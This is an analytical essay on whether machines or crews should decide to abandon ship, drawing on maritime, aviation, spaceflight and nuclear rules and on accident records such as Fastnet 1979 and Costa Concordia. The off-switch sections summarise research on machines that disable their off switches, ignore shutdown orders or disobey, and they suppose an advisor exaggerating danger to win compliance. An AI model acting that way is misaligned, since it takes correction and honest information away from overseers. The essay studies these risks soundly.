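Suppose ships' masters make the wrong decision in 10% of emergencies, for unrelated reasons, and a program does so in 5%. The program is better on average, but if its fault appears only in extreme cold, all its errors may come in one winter storm, when rescue services are already stretched. However, engineers who find the fault can correct it on every ship faster than anyone could retrain a thousand masters.

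The argument is weaker aboard a single ship, because a master with final authority can also force everyone into one mistake. Across a fleet, human authority protects against a common fault only if the masters think for themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a human in the loop stops being a useful safeguard if they treat the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge.

Mill argued that governments should spread power as widely as efficiency allows, and collect information at a centre that shares it with everyone. A fleet could apply this idea by pooling its accident data in one program and leaving each decision to the people aboard.

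### Fear, group pressure and delay

The first argument against giving the crew the last word is that they may be frightened, exhausted or breathing smoke when they decide. A junior officer who believes the ship is lost may keep quiet because the captain sounds confident, and the captain may take the silence for agreement. People can also trust a human voice too much. In 2002, an airliner's crew over Überlingen followed a controller's instruction to descend although their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb, and their plane collided with another.

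A reason to stay can easily look like a bias. A study of Katrina survivors reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Why do some people ignore evacuation orders?* (2009) found that those who stayed saw themselves as connected to their neighbours and dependent on one another, not as passive or powerless. Such ties can keep a whole group in danger, but the members might defend them even after calm reflection. A program that counted every refusal to leave as panic would misclassify these people.

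Delay is a more direct problem, because a sudden capsize or explosion may leave no time for a human to decide. Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* quotes the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren, who says meaningful control requires real authority, awareness of the situation and enough time. Her co-author Stig Ole Johnsen adds that people have to step in when they have been least engaged. A captain who has ten seconds to veto an automatic evacuation after six quiet hours on watch has final authority only in name.

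A quick decision matters less when the evacuation itself is slow. Boarding and launching lifeboats can take half an hour, so giving the order ten seconds sooner will seldom save anyone on a large ship, though it could save people in an aircraft that is breaking up.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of when a machine does better by leaving a decision to a human. The paper concerns AI systems that might disable their own off switches, but the model also fits an evacuation.

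The machine is considering an action, such as starting an evacuation, and it is built to do what is best for the human. It does not know the action's true value, *U*, which may be positive or negative. It moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, without asking. The result is *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, or in this case do nothing. The result is 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either approves it, which gives *U*, or refuses, which gives 0.

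A perfectly rational human who knows *U* approves the action whenever *U* is zero or more and refuses otherwise. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the machine's other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

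Suppose the danger is real with probability 0.6 and absent with probability 0.4. Relative to staying, evacuating is worth +10 if the danger is real and −20 if it isn't, because it would then injure people for nothing.

- Acting alone yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Doing nothing yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the evacuation is good or bad. Good evacuations then add 6 × (1 − *e*) and bad ones subtract 8 × *e*, so deferring yields 6 − 14*e*. This falls to zero when *e* is 6/14, or about 43%. Above that rate, the machine does better by doing nothing than by deferring.

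A human who is wrong 40% of the time is a poor judge, yet deferring still pays here because the machine is so unsure. The tolerance for error shrinks as the machine's own estimate becomes more decisive:

| Machine's probability that evacuating is right | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
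| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last two rows, the alternative to deferring is to evacuate without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The kind of error matters too. In the 60% case, a crew who refuse 40% of good evacuations and approve 5% of bad ones achieve 3.2. A crew with those two rates reversed achieve only 2.5, because an unnecessary evacuation does so much harm in this example.

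Delay also weakens the case for deferring, as the argument from fast dangers holds. If waiting for an answer halves the value of a good evacuation, deferring in the 60% case stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 27% instead of 43%. In the 90% case, acting at once yields 7, while deferring yields 4.5 even if the human never makes a mistake.

### When obedience costs too much

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that estimates what a human cares about from a series of orders, then chooses the action that best fits the estimate, even if this means disobeying. They proved that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a machine with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains most from disobeying the people who make the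 worst decisions.

The result changes when the machine's model is wrong. In simulations, machines whose models omitted something the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than machines that always followed orders. Machines whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than those that always followed orders. Suppose a master keeps his crew aboard to spare a helicopter crew a flight through a storm. A program that counts only the lives on the ship cannot represent his reason, so it will treat his deliberate choice as a mistake.

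Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The machine obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". The case for caution is stronger in evacuations, because a ship's program may never receive ten real orders to abandon ship, and a crew's behaviour in drills may be a poor guide to what they care about in a fire.

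The system's model of human error needs similar care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a frightened crew may make more. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a machine that wrongly makes this standard assumption can learn so badly that it would do better to ignore the human's behaviour and keep its initial estimate. If the machine models the errors correctly, though, irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour would.

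### Objections to the game

The basic result depends on strong assumptions: the machine and the human have the same goal, the human knows the action's true value, asking the human has no downside, there is only one decision, and the machine's probabilities are sound. Critics have challenged most of these.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small amount of human error can be enough to end a machine's deference. In his example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for a user. It is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always accurate, but if they mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning, since a machine could gain by hearing a person's answer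 while remaining free to ignore it. A system may therefore have an incentive to consult its crew without having one to obey them.

Neth also has a broader objection. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but if people can give misleading answers, whether the machine defers depends on its starting probabilities, which may be just as hard to specify.

Another problem is that neither side may know the action's true value. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their example a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

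| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So in this game the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational.

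If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could approve the two good combinations, refuse the two bad ones and achieve an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely have sole authority. This is a strong argument for an advisory system that shows its evidence as well as its recommendation. But an emergency display read in thirty seconds can communicate only part of that evidence. Partial communication is less dependable, and Garber and colleagues show that it can make an optimal machine defer less.

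Asking too often can also make a machine's requests uninformative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a game in which asking and checking both carry penalties. If the machine asks in good and bad cases alike, the human can't tell them apart and may block good proposals along with the bad. Similarly, if a program asked for confirmation at every small change in the flooding, its requests wouldn't help a master tell which change was serious.

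Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worries about programming errors. In one of his games, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a wrongly specified goal. In half of those cases it ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. That contributes −2.5 to the expected result, more than the possible gains can make up. With a fixed override that always obeys the order, a result of 0.9 is possible. Carey therefore prefers to make safety depend on one small, verified component rather than on the machine's whole model being correct. He also shows that a faulty machine may avoid situations where the override works.

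An advisory system with no connection to the alarms or boats is a simple version of Carey's safeguard. It cannot act without the crew, so there is no off switch to protect. But it could still influence their decisions through what it displays. For example, if its designers scored it on how often crews complied, it might learn to exaggerate the danger.

### When the crew disagree among themselves

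Giving the crew the last word doesn't settle what to do if three of them want to leave and three want to stay. The first question is whether they can separate. If there are two rafts, and those who stay can manage without the others, each person can take the risk they prefer. A space station crew with one return capsule cannot do this without stranding someone. A ship's crew cannot do it either if the only people who can run the pumps want to leave.

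When the group has to act together, someone will face a risk they rejected. A vote does not solve this, because a majority has no obvious right to risk a minority's lives. A commander's decision has the same defect, but it is faster and everyone knows in advance who will make it. Mill holds that people may regulate their joint affairs by agreement and should generally keep such agreements, although they may release one another from them. Mutual release is little help to a sailor who wants to leave when the others do not. But Mill also doubts that people should be denied all liberty to withdraw from any agreement, except one about money. This supports letting a person leave without the others when it does not endanger them.

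Letting the system break a tie among the crew would give it final authority in exactly the cases where people found the decision hardest. Crew members can still change their minds because of its estimate, but they should not count the estimate as an extra vote if half of them formed their opinions by reading the system's display.

### Should it be easier to leave than to forbid leaving?

A rule could let any officer start an evacuation but require the captain, or several people, to forbid one. At Heathrow in 2016, a flight attendant began an evacuation when the cabin crew could not reach the commander. A rule requiring his approval would have kept everyone in the smoke.

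The leaving threshold provides an argument for evacuating when either the machine or the crew recommends it. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the crew 80%, their errors are independent, and danger is initially 50% likely. If the machine recommends leaving and the crew recommend staying, the probability of danger is about 69%. If their positions are reversed, it is about 31%. Both figures are above the 10% threshold for the workboat in a rough sea, so everyone on it should leave in either case.

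In the storm, where the threshold was 40%, the crew's warning alone would no longer justify leaving. If danger is much less likely to begin with, both probabilities fall and the rule may fail in the rough sea as well. An asymmetric rule therefore suits places where leaving is fairly safe, such as an aircraft at a gate. It suits a submarine on the seabed much less, because escaping may kill people who could have waited for rescue.

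Giving more people the power to start an evacuation also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of six people has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to leave when there is no danger, and a 70% chance of recognising a real one. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

| Number who must agree to start | Unnecessary evacuation when there is no danger | Evacuation when the danger is real |
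|---|---|---|
| Any one | 26% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 3% | 99% |
| All six | almost 0% | 12% |

Requiring two people to agree prevents most of the unnecessary evacuations and loses very little protection. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real crew members hear the same alarms and influence one another.

An asymmetric rule suits preparatory actions even where leaving is dangerous. Anyone, including the machine, might be allowed to call the crew to their muster stations, because the captain can send them back. Letting the machine forbid an escape is much harder to justify. If it locked the boats, it would need to be right about the danger outside and about every reason the crew might have for leaving, and a mistake could trap them.

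### The strongest case on each side

The best case for machine authority involves passengers. In a hypothetical example, a fire is spreading towards a ferry's lifeboats. The master refuses to sound the alarm, although his officers are urging him to and a program with a long record of accurate warnings in such fires recommends it. The passengers cannot see the fire and never agreed to risk their lives on his judgement. An unnecessary muster would leave them in the cold for an hour, which is a much smaller harm than losing the lifeboats, as they could if he waits. Respecting the master's refusal would protect his authority at the expense of the people it exists to serve.

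The strongest argument for human authority is that the crew may be better able to handle damage nobody anticipated. For example, a collision might break a sensor that feeds three displays, and the program might report an 85% chance of sinking while a sailor stands in the supposedly flooded compartment and finds it dry. Evacuating would be dangerous if it were dark, the sea were freezing and the nearest ship were hours away. A master with the last word could consider both the program's warning and the sailor's report. If the program had the last word, the sailor's report would help only if the designers had provided a way to enter it and the program gave it enough weight.

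A designer has to choose the rule before knowing which of these emergencies will occur. According to Dworkin's entry, the choice depends on whether anyone can recognise in advance the cases in which interference does more good than harm. If so, a rule can permit interference only in those cases. For evacuations, this would require knowing how often the machine and the crew are each right when they disagree, which may be very different from how often they are right overall. Without such figures, the case for leaving the decision with people is stronger for an unfamiliar emergency at sea than for a well-understood fire with an easy way out.

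## What law and technical standards say

On a merchant ship, the law gives a person, the master, final authority over safety decisions. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which covers passenger ships and most larger cargo ships on international voyages, requires the company that runs a ship to state in its safety procedures that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, no one, including the owner, the charterer and the company, may prevent the master from making a decision that he judges necessary to protect life. Elsayed, in *MASS*, an article for fellow ship's officers, calls this authority "supreme and overriding".

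These rules protect the master mainly from commercial pressure, such as an owner who wants to avoid paying for a tow. They refer to people and companies but don't mention machines. A program that locked the lifeboats against the master would probably still break the SOLAS rule, because the company that installed it may not restrict the master's decision. A program that only recommended staying would not break the rule. A harder case is a company that installs such a program and then disciplines masters who reject its advice, because they would keep their legal authority but could lose their jobs for using it.

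A government may also have its own power to force people to evacuate. When the US Coast Guard forced the master of the Northern Voyager to leave, the appeals court relied on the Coast Guard's statutory power to rescue people, which the master's authority over the ship's company did not override.

### The order to abandon ship

IMO's *Resolution MSC.47(66)* (1996) rewrote the SOLAS chapter on life-saving equipment. It requires a muster list, which sets out everyone's emergency duties and how the order to abandon ship will be given. The regulation on muster lists sets no conditions for giving the order. A cargo ship must be able to launch its boats and rafts, with everyone in them, within 10 minutes of the abandon-ship signal, not counting the time the master takes to decide.

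The muster list must also name substitutes for key people who become disabled. If smoke overcomes the master, under SOLAS another person therefore takes over his duties. An exception that let a machine act when the master is incapacitated would matter only if the substitutes were disabled too.

*MGN 71 Amendment 1* (2025), the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance on musters and drills, says the master can give the order to abandon ship by signal or word of mouth, as long as everyone aboard will receive and understand it, including emergency parties in remote parts of the ship. The general emergency alarm, seven or more short blasts followed by a long one, calls people to their muster stations. The crew should explain to passengers that this alarm does not mean "abandon ship".

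On a cargo ship, the same guidance allows an automatic fire alarm to summon the crew to their muster stations, although the general alarm should also sound on the whistle. A machine can therefore start preparations without anyone's approval, but the master still gives the order to leave.

### What a computer may recommend on a passenger ship

Regulation 29 of the same SOLAS chapter requires every passenger ship to have a "decision support system" on the bridge. A printed emergency plan is enough, so the system need not be computerized. The plan must cover all foreseeable emergencies, including fire, damage to the ship, pollution, security threats, accidents to people, cargo accidents and requests for help from other ships. It must also help the master deal with several emergencies at once, such as a fire after a collision.

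The ship's flag state (the country that registers it) may also accept a computer on the bridge, but only in addition to the printed plan. The computer must hold the same information and be able to present "a list of recommended actions". Since the 1990s, SOLAS has thus allowed a machine to recommend actions (level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). The regulation does not exclude "abandon ship" from the list, but it gives the computer no power to carry out any of the actions.

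A program that only displayed the printed checklists on a screen would meet the standard for the computer. The regulation doesn't require the computer to estimate whether the ship will sink or to compare staying with leaving, and it sets no limit on false alarms.

IMO's *Recommendations on a Decision Support System for Masters on Passenger Ships* (1995) describe masters searching through several manuals with different layouts while the emergency developed, and instrument displays that made dangerous trends hard to see. They recommend emergency plans and a computer that monitors the ship's draught and heel, the water level in every compartment below the main deck, the watertight doors, and the temperature and smoke in all compartments. The computer would sound an alarm when a reading passed a limit or began to follow a critical trend. Regulation 29 made the plans compulsory a year later but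 did not itself require the sensors. The regulation therefore helps masters recall procedures more than it helps them locate flooding.

Another SOLAS rule, set out in IMO's *Draft Amendment to SOLAS Regulation II-1/8-1*, requires larger passenger ships built from 2014 to have either a stability computer aboard or support from shore in case of flooding. It would not have applied to Helge Ingstad, because SOLAS does not cover warships. The rule's stated purpose is to give the master information for a "safe return to port", so it bears more directly on whether the ship can reach port than on when to evacuate. These are separate questions because a ship that is unfit to sail to port may still float for many hours.

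### The MASS Code

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships on which computers or remote operators do work that the crew would otherwise do, even if people are still aboard. It could apply to a freighter that steers itself while engineers tend the engines, but not to a passenger ferry.

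The Code is voluntary, and most of its provisions use "should" where SOLAS uses "shall". IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, governments can try out the voluntary version.

IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out. These are the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000. Equipment counts as autonomous if it can determine any control action without human intervention under specified conditions. Read literally, this definition covers a program that only analyses flooding and is not connected to the alarms or boats. An advisory system could therefore come under the Code's rules on autonomous functions.

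The Code defines "override" as taking over functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation, as when a master takes the steering back from a computer. The definition does not cover a machine taking a decision away from the master. No paragraph addresses that case directly, but paragraph 11.2.3 calls for companies to maintain "the principle of the overriding authority of the master" in their safety procedures, which counts strongly against allowing it.

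### Taking control from the machine

Paragraph 8.7 calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to supervise the system, interpret its output and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, and should always be ready to take over without risk to the outcome.

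Those conditions are hard to meet in an emergency. If a collision opens three compartments at night, a newly woken officer won't have ample time, even with a well-designed display. The Code sets no minimum time, so the designer and the flag state have to work out what "ample" means for each function.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between defining autonomy as the absence of human intervention and requiring human oversight throughout. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under such a code. She worked from a draft, but the adopted text contains both provisions. They are compatible if the machine normally works alone and a person can step in. The practical difficulty, which Stig Ole Johnsen raised, is that this person may have had little to do until then.

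Under the oversight requirements in paragraph 10.7 of the Code, software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information. It should also let them check its performance, override it quickly enough to limit the risk, and provide their own input. A sailor who found a supposedly flooded compartment dry would need to provide such input, but the Code does not specify how much weight the software should give it.

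Under paragraph 13.4.3, dedicated human operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm goes off and keep control until the emergency is over. The paragraph does not require an autonomous system to stop and hand over control, so the system could keep operating during a fire until someone intervened.

Paragraph 16.5, on navigation, contains the most concrete rule on overriding a machine. The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple and independent of that system, and should let a person take control immediately. This resembles the fixed override that Carey proposed. The Code has similar provisions for starting and stopping fire-protection equipment by hand, but none for an automatic signal to abandon ship.

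### Alarms and flooding information

IMO recommends one automatic action that affects everyone aboard. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. This alarm only alerts people and does not send them to the boats.

The Code also recommends that the means of detecting a fire be independent of the means of confirming it. This would reduce the risk of counting one faulty sensor twice, as a crew might have done at Gatwick. A separate principle is that one situation should, if practicable, produce no more than one alert. That would spare the master from too many alarms, but software that merged two independent readings into one alert would need to show that both sensors had detected the danger.

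For flooding, the Code calls for a stability control system. The system should suggest remedies when an undamaged ship no longer meets the stability criteria. After damage, it should report which compartments have flooded and how the ship is floating, to help assess whether the ship will survive. The Code does not call for it to recommend a response at that stage or to forecast when the ship might capsize, so the master would still have to estimate the available time.

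### A master aboard whenever anyone else is

A master may command an uncrewed ship from a remote operations centre. If crew or other people are aboard, paragraph 14.2.1 of the Code calls for the master to be physically present to ensure their safety. More than one master may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time.

While the Code was still being drafted, Elsayed argued for keeping a master aboard, with exemptions near the coast, where help is close. He reasoned partly that a master on the ship shares the danger, so self-preservation makes him careful. This argument is weaker for evacuations than for deciding whether to sail into a storm, because self-preservation can also lead a master to leave too soon. It may have done so on the Costa Concordia, whose captain was ashore before many of his passengers. A better reason is that the master knows the ship first-hand and does not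 depend on a satellite link for that knowledge.

### What the Code leaves out about abandoning ship

The Code has no chapter on evacuation or life-saving equipment. It mentions abandonment only once, in paragraph 18.2.4, under which remote operators should be able to take all decisions necessary for safe remote operation, "including support for abandonment of the MASS". The paragraph does not define "support", which could mean calling rescuers, lowering a boat or giving the order. The Code also does not specify who should recommend leaving, what evidence a recommendation needs, or whether software may sound the signal by itself.

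The Code supplements SOLAS, so the existing rules on muster lists and boats still apply, and this gap does not amount to permission. When the master is aboard, the order to leave is still his to give.

The gap matters more when the master is ashore. An uncrewed ship may pick up survivors from another wreck, and the Code recommends that they have a way to talk to the remote operations centre. Once they are aboard, though, paragraph 14.2.1 calls for a master to be physically present, and nobody can put one on a ship in mid-ocean at short notice. If that ship then caught fire and lost its link to shore, the survivors would have to rely on each other and the autonomous system. This is close to the situation an incapacity exception is meant for, since the survivors may be fit and alert but not know how to launch the boats. The Code offers no specific guidance on this situation.

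IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the committee's agreement that the Code did not need, "at this stage", separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties. This leaves unclear whether a master could, before sailing, authorise a program to give the order to leave under stated conditions, which is the kind of advance consent that Dworkin's seat-belt example supports. The committee also deferred a Saudi proposal on interaction between people and automation to the "experience-building phase", a trial period after adoption. It planned to draw up a framework for that phase in December 2026.

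### Aircraft

Aviation law gives an aircraft's commander much the same authority as a ship's master has. US rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation, and EU rules let the commander give any order needed for the safety of those aboard.

An aircraft evacuation has to be much faster than a ship evacuation. To certify an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. People in a burning cabin may not have time to wait for an order from the cockpit, so airline procedures usually let cabin crew start an evacuation themselves in obvious and immediate danger, such as an uncontrollable fire, dense smoke, severe structural damage or a landing on water. Crew normally try to reach the pilots first and go ahead if nobody answers, as at Heathrow in 2016, or if there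 is no time.

The details of evacuation procedures vary because each airline writes its own under its regulator's supervision. In all of them, a person has to recognise the danger. A smoke detector can alert the crew, but it does not open the doors or inflate the slides.

Aviation also has a rule for conflicts between a machine and a person. If the collision-avoidance system and a controller give a pilot opposite instructions, as they did over Überlingen, international rules now explicitly require the pilot to follow the system unless that would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre and can refuse it on those grounds. This rule suits a system with one narrow task and only seconds to do it. Few stay-or-leave decisions are like that, because they also require weighing the danger outside.

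### Spacecraft

NASA's human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before it carries the agency's astronauts, require the system to monitor the rocket during launch and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure. In a capsule, an abort is an evacuation in which the crew stay in their seats while the capsule leaves the rocket. A Soyuz crew survived an automatic abort in 2018, although that Russian spacecraft was subject to different rules.

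The leaving threshold shows why this exception is reasonable. On an exploding rocket, a person who stays is almost certain to die, so *s* is close to 1. If the escape system would kill 2% of those who use it, the threshold is about 2%. There may also be a second or less to act, so asking the crew would use up the available time and sending anyone to check would be pointless.

The crew must also be able to start an abort themselves. They must be able to override the automation, including the automatic start of an abort, as long as the override would not directly cause a catastrophe. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance when it is safe to let a person intervene. An astronaut could hardly use the override in the last second before an explosion, so it is more useful in slower situations, such as when the crew need to disable an automatic function that has begun to go wrong.

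### Nuclear power stations

In the most serious class of accident at an American nuclear power station, the station's emergency director recommends actions to protect the public, such as evacuating some areas and telling people elsewhere to stay indoors, but state or local officials decide whether to order them. Federal rules require the station to be able to notify those officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

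Computers help by projecting radiation doses from the weather and the expected release. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises evacuation or sheltering when people would otherwise receive about 10 to 50 millisieverts over four days. The rules for ships have no such published threshold for action, though this one is a dose and not a probability of death. Officials can still choose shelter if snow has blocked the roads or if the release would overtake people in their cars.

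Federal planning guidance has also long barred the person in charge at the station from delegating the decision to recommend protective actions. A computer may calculate the dose, but a named person must decide what to recommend based on the result, and a different person must act on that recommendation.

This division makes sense because the station's staff know the reactor and the officials know the roads, schools and hospitals. It also leaves the choice of whom to put at risk to people who answer to the public. The division would be hard to copy on a ship because the master usually has to judge both the damage and the danger outside, and the radio may fail before anyone ashore can reply. Shore experts could still do the job of the station's staff if a passenger ship were flooding slowly and had a working link to shore.

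### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of these rules apply to one industry, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) applies more generally to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe stop with a stop button or similar procedure.

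An advisory system can meet the last requirement easily, because nothing happens to the boats when it stops. A machine that launches lifeboats automatically might have no safe state to stop in once a full boat is halfway down the ship's side. The requirement is therefore easier to meet for systems that leave irreversible steps to people.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

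Even then, it will not directly govern most of the systems discussed here. Marine equipment and civil aircraft remain under their own safety laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as SEAREX, are outside the Act. Article 14 requires that someone be able to reject the machine's output, but it does not specify whether final authority belongs to the master, an officer ashore or someone else.

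### The arrangements compared

| Setting | Who recommends | Who decides | May a machine act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger ship (SOLAS and ISM Code) | Officers; a computer may list recommended actions | The master | Regulation 29 lets it recommend only |
| Cargo ship under the MASS Code | Not specified for abandonment | The master, who should be aboard if anyone else is | It may sound alarms; no rule on the order to leave |
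| Airliner | Cabin crew, controllers or firefighters | The commander, or cabin crew in obvious danger | No |
| NASA launch | Onboard monitoring and ground controllers | The crew, ground controllers or the automatic system | Yes, to abort a launch |
| US nuclear power station | The station's emergency director | State or local officials | No |
| High-risk AI under Article 14 | The AI system, if built to advise | Not specified | Possibly, if people can oversee and stop it |

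Only the launch rules clearly allow a machine to carry out an evacuation by itself, in cases where staying is almost certainly fatal and there is no time to ask. That supports keeping a person in charge elsewhere, but only to a limited extent, because regulators wrote many of these rules before any machine could have given useful advice. Regulation 29 dates from 1996, when a printed plan was a reasonable minimum, so it is not evidence that masters judge flooding better than a modern program would.

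Written rules also can't show how people will use their authority. The captain of the Costa Concordia had full authority under SOLAS to order an evacuation, but took more than an hour to do so. A surveyor can confirm that an override works, but not that a tired master will decide to use it while an alarm is sounding and the ship is listing.

Drills provide only part of the missing evidence. In the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance, an abandon-ship drill begins with the general alarm, after which people muster, put on lifejackets and prepare the boats. This tests how well a crew can leave once ordered to, but not whether the master would give the order at the right time or what he would do if a computer recommended the opposite. The guidance also calls for training in the decision support system, which could include such a disagreement but doesn't have to.

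The MASS Code could eventually help fill this gap. IMO recommends that ships record their operations, including automated decisions, in enough detail to reconstruct them, and keep the data for at least 30 days. If a master rejects a machine's advice on one of these ships, investigators should be able to find out what the machine recommended and which readings it used, but they would still have to ask the master why he disagreed.

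## Accident investigations: crews that stayed and crews that left

An advisory system is useful only if crews decide better with it than without it, and accident reports are the main record of how they decide without it. In the 1979 Fastnet Race, some yacht crews died after leaving boats that stayed afloat. In 2012, the order to abandon the cruise ship Costa Concordia came late. On the South Korean ferry Sewol in 2014, the crew told passengers to stay in their cabins and never withdrew the instruction. In 2010, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 kept everyone aboard while the airliner leaked fuel near very hot brakes, and everyone got off unharmed.

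No machine recommended staying or leaving in any of these accidents, so everything below about how one might have helped is inference.

### The 1979 Fastnet Race

The Fastnet Race runs from the south coast of England round a rock off southern Ireland and back. On the night of 13 August 1979, a storm with winds of more than 60 knots hit the fleet of 303 yachts. The lifeboat charity RNLI reproduces a 12.15am forecast of a severe gale, with storm force 10 in places. According to Yachting World, the storm warning came too late for most crews to run for shelter.

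Each skipper had authority over one boat and knew little about the others. A yacht that had just rolled over, lost its mast and taken in water could easily seem more dangerous than an unused liferaft. Trophy rolled and lost her mast at around midnight, and her crew took to their raft. Yachting World records that the raft capsized repeatedly and tore in two, and that three of the crew died. On another yacht, Grimalkin, three of the crew left in a raft because they believed the two men still aboard were dead. Both were alive, and a helicopter later rescued one of them from the yacht.

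In the 1979 Fastnet race, 15 competitors died and crews abandoned 24 yachts, only five of which sank. The organisers' inquiry sent questionnaires to the skippers and crews of every yacht and analysed 669 replies, according to Yachting Monthly. The RYA's *1979 Fastnet race inquiry report* (1979) linked seven of the deaths to liferafts, and the yachts those seven people had left were later found afloat.

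Even when an abandoned yacht is found afloat the next day, its crew might have died had they stayed aboard. One of the two men left on Grimalkin died before help came. Sir Peter Johnson's crew stayed on Innovation through repeated knockdowns. His account in Yachting World describes a broken tooth, a cut arm and a cracked rib, and the first knockdown threw the helmsman overboard. The helmsman's harness held and the others got him back, which would have been much harder from a raft.

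An adviser could have helped these skippers by telling them what usually happens to a yacht after it rolls. Around 75 yachts capsized that night and five sank, so a capsize was a poor sign that a boat was about to sink. A skipper who had seen only his own boat roll could not have known that. An adviser built before the race would also have lacked these figures, because they came from the inquiry. It would also have needed to survive a capsize and assess damage to a hull that the crew could hardly inspect in the dark.

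After the race, sailors concluded that they should stay with a yacht for as long as possible. The RNLI advises crews not to abandon a yacht until sinking is inevitable, and Speares, in *Left for dead in a raging sea*, says not to until you absolutely have to. This is good advice when the choice is between a floating yacht and a raft in a storm, but it can be too strict when rescuers are close. Three yachts flooded severely during or after the 2024 Newport Bermuda Race, and their crews abandoned them. US Sailing's *Gunga Din Inquiry Report* (2025) records that everyone was rescued without injury and that all three yachts later sank. If the crews had waited until they were certain of sinking, they might have had to leave in worse conditions.

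### Costa Concordia

The Costa Concordia had 4,229 people aboard when she hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio at 21:45 on 13 January 2012. She lost propulsion and main power at once. The official Italian report, the Marine Casualties Investigative Body's *Cruise Ship Costa Concordia*, reconstructs the next hour from the voyage recorder and interviews:

| Time | What the bridge had learned | What the bridge did |
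|---|---|---|
| 21:51 | Water was in two adjacent compartments | At 21:54, told passengers there was a blackout and the situation was under control |
| 22:01 | Three compartments had flooded | At 22:07, told the coast guard only about the blackout |
| 22:30 | Water had reached the bulkhead deck, and the chief engineer suggested abandoning ship | At 22:33, sounded the general emergency alarm |
| 22:36 | The list was increasing | Told passengers to go to their muster stations |
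| 22:48 | The ship was aground, and two officers asked the master to give the signal to abandon | Waited for the second anchor |
| 22:54 | The list was still increasing | The master's deputy announced "abandon ship" |

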